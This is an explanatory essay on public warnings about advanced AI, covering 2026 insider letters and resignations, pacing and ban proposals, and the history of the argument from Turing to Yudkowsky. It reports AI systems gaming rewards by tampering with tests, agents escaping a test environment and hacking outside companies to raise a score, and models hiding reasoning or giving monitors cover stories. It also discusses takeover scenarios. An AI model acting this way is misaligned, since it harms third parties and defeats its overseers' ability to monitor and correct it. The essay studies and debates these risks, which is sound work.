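# Insider warnings and calls for public urgency about advanced AI

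## Who gives these warnings and what they ask for

In July 2026 an employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in an unsigned public comment that many people outside the leading AI companies, including politicians, still suspect that reports of AI's abilities are marketing. The employee added that people inside the companies argue over whether AI will be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four".

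Since 1951, people who build, study or govern artificial intelligence have warned the public that the technology may come to exceed human control and that society should face this now. An insider here is anyone whose technical work on AI, or whose position in a body that builds or governs it, gives such a warning weight. The Anthropic comment is one of 70 by signers of an open letter from AI company staff, which *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces in full. The comments differ considerably, even though their writers all signed the same letter.

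### The vocabulary

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and to the companies that train them, often called labs. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary widely, so two people who give different dates for AGI may just be using different definitions. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the campaigning nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defines it slightly more strictly, as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when such a capability will arrive.

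Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because companies train models largely by reward. The model tries things, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A developer who wants working software might reward a model each time its code passes a set of tests, but a model that tampers with the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the program. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more capable systems get better at gaming rewards in this way and may bypass safety guardrails when cheating is rewarded. In July 2026, it came to light that agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had left a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. They did so to score higher on a cybersecurity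 evaluation, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, which may make progress accelerate. Alex Cloud, who works at Anthropic, described an early stage of this in his comment on the letter. A year earlier, he wrote his own code and asked Claude for suggestions. Now he writes none; he gives high-level instructions and Claude runs the experiments. If those experiments yield a better model, that model can take over more of the next round. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic (the stage that produces the base models behind Claude), reported the same shift in infrastructure, code optimization and the design of experiments. He added that he was not sure if or where it would level off.

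A pause is a halt to some training or development, either for a stated time or until a condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2, proposes a conditional pause that depends on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities were discovered. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily halting. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. He distinguishes pacing from stopping or pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

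### The speakers

The founders of the field have decades of experience with its methods and can compare present claims with earlier ones that failed. They usually cannot see unreleased models unless a company shows them. Their reputations are secure and their income seldom depends on a product launch, so it is harder to accuse them of self-interest, although their fame can also draw attention to a poor forecast. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have all endorsed warnings, but the founders disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people overstate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover and worries more about a few firms controlling what everyone reads, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State.

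Current employees have the most recent knowledge of how the next model behaves, what internal tests found and how quickly the work is going. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter endorsed by Bengio, Hinton and Russell, that AI companies held substantial non-public information about risks and safeguards, with only weak duties to share some of it with governments and no duty to share any with civil society. Current employees who speak up risk their jobs, and perhaps their careers in a small industry. According to TIME, six of the thirteen people behind the letter stayed anonymous, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. By September 2026 speaking up seems to have become less risky, at least at Anthropic, where key staff publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning, as Nolan (2026) reported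 in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Employees' views also have limits, because many see mainly their own team's work, and those with shares in the company have a reason to hope that the danger is manageable.

Former employees have the same knowledge only up to the date they left, and in this field it becomes outdated within months. What they risk depends on the terms they left under. Quartz reported that in 2024, OpenAI staff who refused to sign strict confidentiality agreements lost their equity in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, signed the 2024 letter. Former employees may gain an audience and, like anyone who quits, have a motive to show that they were right to leave.

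Executives know the most, including the budgets and training plans, and they can act on their own warnings. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Executives also have the most money at stake. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative commentary site Hot Air, set his proposals beside a stock market flotation at about $1.5 trillion and argued that the outside auditors he wants would come from circles that Anthropic and its associates fund. The charge is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. It offers a motive for the warnings but doesn't address whether the danger is real, since a rule can benefit a company and still be needed. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a distortion in the other direction. In posts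 quoted by Jain in *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check what he heard, but commercial interest could plausibly push executives either way, since alarm makes a product seem powerful and also unsettles customers and regulators.

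Officials who oversee AI know what companies have told them. In the United States, intelligence agencies also screen some frontier models before release, under a voluntary arrangement. Many officials rely on the labs or the labs' critics for technical judgment, and voters can reward them for sounding alarmed or for staying calm. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to slow down together. Their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), called recent misbehaviour by AI models a warning shot, meaning a limited incident that people take as evidence of a larger danger.

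### The forms

A resignation statement is persuasive because of what the speaker has given up. It is usually a few paragraphs on social media and seldom contains evidence that readers could test, partly because former employees still have a duty of confidentiality to the company. In a typical case, Bilal Chughtai announced in a post that he had left a safety research job at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Hindustan Times article *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* is based on that post.

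Open letters leave out detail so that more people will sign them. The shortest, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), is a single sentence that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The nonprofit wanted to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer who privately favours slowing down will probably not act if she thinks she is alone. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, said the July 2026 letter was meant to make coordination possible by showing people at the various labs, in China as well as the US, that the others also want to slow down.

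Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, objected that the phrase "emerging risks" in the July letter was vague. He suspected that readers would take it to mean today's security breaches, while signers could privately mean the end of humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that plainer language would have drawn fewer signatures.

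An essay has one author and room for reasons, exceptions and numbers, so critics can hold the author to specific claims. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) takes about 4,000 words to set out principles for legislation. Testimony lets legislators ask the speaker follow-up questions, which no post or letter allows. Representative Greg Casar of Texas had this in mind in November 2026 when he said that Americans deserved to hear directly from worried lab employees (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

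Casar was responding to a report by Mills that drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Anonymous accounts like this reveal the most about what happens inside the companies, but they are also the hardest for the public to check. The sources said that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a cover story. An employee who published this by name would very likely have lost their job. But readers cannot tell which sources ran the tests and which heard about them secondhand, and they have to trust Mills's selection. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that the company might hold back even to its own detriment.

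### The requests

The mildest request is to acknowledge the danger. A government could endorse the 2023 extinction sentence and change nothing.

The next request is for disclosure, which binds companies without restricting development. Hilton and colleagues asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to set up a verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected, and not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

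A third group wants to prepare ways to slow AI development. More than 1,200 lab employees, by Fortune's (2026) count, signed the July 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a distinction that Mowshowitz complained opponents tended to ignore from the start.

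Others, including Amodei and the state lawmakers, ask for slower progress now. The lawmakers want the labs to coordinate. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills go further and say companies should stop training new models entirely.

Prohibition is at the far end of the range. The Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would make the ban permanent. The ordering is a little rough at this end, because a ban on superintelligence alone might spare most products now on sale, while a pacing rule could delay the next model.

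How afraid people are does not neatly match where they fall on this scale. Among the July signers, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not yet think the pace was dangerous and wanted only the option to slow down. His colleague Francesca Surraco wanted binding regulation immediately. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

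Much of the difference comes from beliefs about things other than the danger. Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely, says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, and fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first if democracies halted. Dylan Moore of OpenAI also wants any slowdown to bind rival countries. Luke Drago, of the AI company Thinking Machines, distrusts many pause proposals because they would put control of AI in a few hands. Someone who shared Amodei's fear but rejected all of these points could favour a ban.

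Insiders who give these warnings differ on whether to stay in the industry. Coxon left, while Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, stayed, even though he told Coxon that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) covers the exchange. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves.

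### Three claims in one

Chughtai's resignation post combines three claims that need separate support. He wrote that AI has the potential to kill everyone, that companies might build superintelligence in the next few years, and that time may be running out, so the labs must coordinate to end their race.

Someone who argues that AI could cause catastrophe needs to explain how control would fail and why safeguards would not prevent it, but does not need to predict when. In Chughtai's account, a misaligned superintelligence might escape as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, but with far greater powers. The incident is good evidence that present systems can do unwanted things that their developers fail to prevent. It is weaker evidence about a much more capable system, and it cannot show that the harm would be total. Surveys add informed opinion. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the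 median view among AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts was roughly a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone "if we keep building it". That condition is important, and Amodei rejects the idea that the odds are fixed, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what builders and societies choose to do.

The claim that it could happen soon needs a measured trend and a reason to expect the trend to continue. Insiders have their best evidence here, because they see the work speed up before anyone else does. Still, Cloud and Joseph's experience comes from one company, and AI that speeds up engineers is some way from AI that improves itself unaided. It would also be a mistake to average the dates insiders give, because they refer to different events. The unsigned Anthropic comment gave two years or four for AI to advance itself past human control, Michael Tontchev of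 Meta gave three to ten years for superhuman AI to arrive, and Coxon wrote of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade.

Even if catastrophe is possible and near, it does not follow that the public must act now, because every available measure could make things worse. The case for acting now requires an argument about lead times, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, gave one in her comment on the July letter. She argued that the tools for pacing are hard to design and could do more harm than good if built badly. They may be needed sooner than anyone expects, and nobody can build them reliably during a crisis. Having them does not oblige anyone to use them. She concluded that the work should begin at once, even though nobody knows whether or when pacing will become necessary.

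Her argument assumes that the tools would work and that governments would not abuse them. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI said they might fail if rules covered only public models, because this could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, away from independent scrutiny. The usual argument for involving the public, rather than relying on companies to slow down themselves, is that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so the decision has to come from outside. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI pointed out that voters and legislators cannot make that decision without information that the labs now hold.

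Song's argument for urgency holds even if the forecast is wrong. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii argued in November 2026 that the risks were imminent, and he called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. His argument, unlike Song's, weakens if the risks arrive later than expected.

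## 1951 to 2013: first warnings from computing pioneers

The earliest warnings carried almost no urgency. Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk to a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. He supposed that engineers could build machines that learn from experience. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Once they started thinking, it would probably not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

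The last step is the weakest, because a machine could outthink its makers and still have no power over anything, and Turing did not explain how it would get any. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, whose characters had destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would supplant them. Novelists and playwrights raised this fear before computer scientists did, and the short history in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, begins with Butler and the Czech writer Karel Čapek.

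In another broadcast that year, Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, but he didn't ask anyone to act on it.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

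Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought scientists had a duty to speak up. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In autobiographical passages quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" about new developments to "the greatest publicity" about their possibilities and dangers. He lectured on the subject at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published a version in May 1960.

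Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by disputing the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People who believe this tend to conclude that they can change a machine's course whenever they like. His counterexample was a checkers program that scored each possible move on factors such as pieces lost and freedom to move. Between games, it reviewed its record and adjusted the weight of each factor to favour the choices that had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

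Wiener's main argument was that people may react too slowly to control a machine. An operator has to notice what the machine is doing, understand it and act, and a driver who does this too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch does not help a person who cannot tell when to use it. The problem is worse when the machine learns, because the designer loses track of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions and may work them out only long after it has finished.

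If people cannot interfere effectively once a machine is running, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the example of a factory owner who programs his plant for maximum output of bottles and may go bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also described a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, since enough experience of the real thing would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival.

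In the article, Wiener also compared machines with slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient. He thought that complete intelligence was incompatible with complete obedience, and that Butler's vision of machines dominating people therefore came nearer as machines improved. He asked scientists to use their full imagination to consider where the new techniques might lead, and he denied that adopting them faster was always better, but he did not propose a halt.

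Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a celebrated checkers program of this kind, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the extract given by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the human programmer's, he wrote, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. Except when it malfunctions, a machine puts out only what has been put into it. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

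Samuel has a good answer to the comparison with slaves. A program without wishes has no reason to resent its orders, which greatly weakens any fear of machine dominance that depends on rebellion. But his reply does not solve the problem of the bottle factory's owner. The factory has no will either, and it makes every unsold bottle on the owner's own instruction. Samuel's account even helps explain the harm, since a subsidiary intention can follow strictly from the program without having occurred to the programmer. He also does not solve the problem of speed. A programmer whose program learns to win at checkers wrote the rule for learning, but he does not know which moves will beat him. OpenAI's agents did not need a will of their own to cause the trouble Wiener described when they broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 to raise a test score.

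Samuel kept to his view. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) opens by calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, in draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be crude beside the brain. Samuel thought that new chips had since closed much of this gap, and that foreseeing them would have alarmed Wiener further. He still accepted Wiener's reassuring conclusion of 1952, that machines endanger people only by embodying human stupidity. Samuel could fairly point to twenty years of useful computing without a disaster, but few of those computers chose their own means to a goal, so their record is weak evidence about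 the machines that worried Wiener.

Others put the responsibility on the user. In an article printed with *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, Dr. Fano compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) introduced the subject to business readers through Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice, which made the fear look like an ancient superstition. Wiener had also used the apprentice, but to make the practical point that a boy who has to search the library for the spell that stops the broom may drown before he finds it.

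### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where the two talked about intelligent machines over games of chess. He made his best-known argument in Good (1966), a paper that most later writers date to 1965.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
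2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

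The third step nearly follows from the definition. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it, unless it is already close to some physical limit. But Good assumes that the designer's intelligence is what limits progress in design. A brilliant designer may still have to wait for new chips or the results of slow experiments.

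The fourth step needs much more, because an explosion happens only if each improvement leads to further ones that are large enough and come quickly enough. If the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20. If every round adds 10% instead, ability doubles roughly every seven rounds without limit, and growth is also rapid in calendar time as long as the rounds do not become much longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, later recast Good's paragraph as a question about the growth that results when a mind reinvests its abilities in improving itself, and he called the problem open. Good's premises therefore do not justify his word "unquestionably", although a process that eventually levels off could still make machines far more capable than people before it does.

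Good had been developing the idea for years. In Good (1962), he started from the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If engineers could build that, they could build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An earlier version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) is closer to Wiener. Good wrote there that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

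In the condition at the end of his 1965 argument, Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, but people would need to be able to trust the machine before they could trust its explanation. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that writers who quote the paragraph often leave out the condition. They also tend to drop the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was urging people to build the machine soon. He thought that humanity faced problems it could not solve alone, and that someone would more likely than not build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

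Good seems to have lost his optimism later. His longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a 1998 autobiographical note, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover. By then, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had brought new readers to Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion by quoting it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

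### Joy and the call to relinquish research

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems, was the first of these figures to ask for research to stop. He was known for his work on operating systems and had not worked on AI. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which appeared on the cover of *Wired* in April 2000, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, described it as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their own work.

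Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons for two reasons. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered microbe or a self-copying robot can multiply, so the harm from a single accident or attack can keep growing. The new technologies might also be within reach of small groups because they might need little beyond knowledge, while a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large installations that governments can watch. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

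Joy therefore called for relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He took the United States' renunciation of biological weapons as evidence that this was possible. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts of intelligent machines had helped to alarm Joy, disagreed. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. The precedent is also less helpful than Joy hoped, because a government can give up biological weapons and still pursue biology, while much of the research that might lead to a dangerous machine also leads to useful ones.

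John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a different objection in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They accused Joy of tunnel vision, arguing that he had projected each technology forward in isolation and left out the governments, courts, companies and protesters that push back and change its course. Genetically modified food, for example, had recently looked unstoppable until public opposition forced its makers to retreat.

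Brown and Duguid were right that Joy had left out the social response, which his own essay was part of. A forecast that holds everyone's behaviour fixed will usually be too gloomy. But they did not show that the response would come in time. People have time to respond to crops, which spread over growing seasons, and shoppers can refuse a product they see on a shelf. Wiener had worried about machines that finish before anyone understands what they are doing, and protest takes longer than switching a machine off. A timely response therefore depends largely on whether a technology does visible, limited harm before it does anything worse.

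For most of the next decade, writers outside the AI industry continued to write about the subject, including Yudkowsky and Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who published a book on it in 2013. The argument that people should prepare because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive became prominent only after that.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists had already halted some of their own work in the 1970s. Molecular biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some of them feared that such bacteria might escape from a laboratory carrying genes from a cancer virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make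 toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Researchers appear to have complied almost everywhere.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that grew stricter with the estimated danger. Laboratories would use physical barriers and weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared harms did not appear.

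Several things made the halt easier than it sounds. It covered a short list of experiments, and any biologist could tell whether hers was on it. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on public grants, so a funder could later enforce the rules. Hardly any companies stood to lose money, since Genentech, the first prominent one in the field, was not founded until 1976. Berg had postponed one of his own experiments before he asked others to wait, which made it hard to accuse him of holding back rivals. The halt could end after about seven months because the weakened bacteria gave scientists a way to continue safely.

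AI resembles this case in that only a few organizations can train the most capable models, and they need huge data centres to do it. Most of the other conditions are missing. The companies depend on private investment and compete for customers, and governments want the technology for their armed forces. Forbidden experiments are also hard to list, because a developer trains a general model and may find out only afterwards that it can break into computer systems. There is also no good equivalent of the weakened bacteria, since a model that cannot act on the outside world loses much of its commercial value.

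Asilomar had critics even as a model for biology. The participants focused largely on laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes, and the public had little part in the decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary halt on some of the research. The 2023 pause letter asked AI companies to stop for six months, about as long as the biologists had waited, but no funding agency could cut off a company that carried on.

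## 2014 to 2022: the case for acting before the date is known

*Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) warned that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. The article ran in The Independent, a British newspaper, in May 2014, when cinemas were showing *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who becomes such a machine. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, was the only one of the four writers who worked in the field. The others, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were physicists.

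They saw no physical law that would stop people from arranging matter to compute better than a brain does, and they repeated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. They wrote that AI's long-term effect depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". They gave no date, but asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilization that planned to arrive in a few decades. Nobody would tell the aliens to call on arrival and then do nothing, they argued, but people were treating AI in much this way. They found little serious research on the risks outside a few nonprofits, including MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

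The alien comparison works well against someone who thinks that having decades left is a reason to relax. But it assumes that the aliens are coming. There had been no such message about advanced AI, and a reader in 2014 could reasonably doubt that advanced AI would arrive, or that anyone could do useful work on it so early.

The second doubt was easier to address. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter with a list of research topics attached. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), said there were concrete directions that researchers could pursue immediately, and summed up the goal as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported that more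 than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January. Over 11,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and all three founders of DeepMind.

LeCun and Yudkowsky could both sign the letter because it asked for so little. It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and it does not ask anyone to slow down. But it helped bring in money. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that four days after the letter came out, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants.

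### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply a few weeks later. In an interview carried in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonize the planet in a few hundred years and then die of its pollution, and someone could accuse him of not caring about them, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post, quotes him at greater length, guessing that the date was hundreds or thousands of years away and adding that he did not know.

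Ng claimed that the problem is far off and that early work on it is useless. The second claim is the stronger objection. Someone designing sewers for a Martian city today would not know where the city would stand or how many people would live in it, and would probably have to start again once it existed. Someone studying the control of AGI in 2015 had a similar difficulty, because nobody knew what kind of program AGI would be.

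He also thought the worry did harm. In 2017 he told Stanford's business school that talk of evil AI served to whitewash a more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford GSB, 2017). Because attention is limited, such talk could do harm even if the distant danger is real.

The comparison is weakest on warning time. A population grows over generations and anyone can count it, so Martian officials would see overpopulation coming and could respond in stages. Good's intelligence explosion might give people much less time. Ng also knew how far away Mars was and that nobody had landed there, but he had no comparable measure of the distance to AGI, as his "I don't know" suggests.

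### Waiting for a fire alarm

Anyone who follows Ng's advice to wait needs a way to tell when to stop. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no agreed signal will ever come.

He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, and he could not remember an alarm that had turned out to be real. People leave anyway, because the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable and nobody will look foolish. He thought there would be many warning signs in AI but no equivalent of the alarm, since people can dispute every sign until someone has built AGI. A person who waits for general agreement will therefore act late, or not at all.

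Much of the essay explains why experts cannot supply the missing signal. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that an expert who says "fifty years" is mostly reporting that he cannot see how to do the thing, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Researchers outside the leading project are even less able to judge the timing, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know.

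The difficulty of current work is also a bad guide to when AGI will arrive. A researcher who struggles all night to make a system work will naturally feel that AGI is remote, but her tools will improve. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he had asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One suggested a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and the other suggested high scores on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. He argued that if the panel could not say with confidence what was impossible in two years, it had no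 basis for confidence about the next several decades.

Milestones do not settle the matter either. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about how far a machine could get at chess without general methods than about progress in AI. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, relied on more general techniques, but he accepted that others could explain it away too. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible example. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored at that level in July 2025, but researchers continued to disagree about how near AGI was.

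Yudkowsky suggested a test for readers who thought a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years was too uncertain to act on. They could imagine that everyone on Earth shared that estimate and agreed on what to do about it. If acting then felt easy, uncertainty had not been what held them back. He also recalled that in MIRI's early years, people who planned to donate "next year" quite often postponed again when that year came.

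One weakness of the essay is that Yudkowsky picked two inventions that arrived much sooner than their inventors expected. A sceptic could pick nuclear fusion power, which is still decades away after decades of work. Yudkowsky conceded that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. His cases show that an expert's sense that a technology is far off is weak evidence, which undermines confident reassurance and confident alarm about equally. One reader who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did granted that a secret project might already have succeeded, but argued that the absence of any sign of one still made this somewhat less likely.

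Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had signed the 2015 letter, believed that useful warning signs existed. He compared them to the canaries that miners once carried to detect gas, and expected ample time to act after the first ones collapsed. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, pointed out that if AGI follows soon after the canaries collapse, people have to start acting before any of them do.

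### The smoke-filled room

The evidence for Yudkowsky's account of alarms comes mainly from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes the procedure. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes the experimenters began to release white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

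Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two confederates, who worked for the experimenters and pretended not to care. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three ordinary participants. In five of the groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each person in a group had behaved like a person alone, all three would have stayed silent less than 2% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so about 98% of the groups should have reported the smoke, but only 38% did.

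Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others, sees that they look calm, and takes this as a sign that nothing is wrong. An engineer at an AI company might do the same in a meeting, reassured by colleagues who seem relaxed partly because she does.

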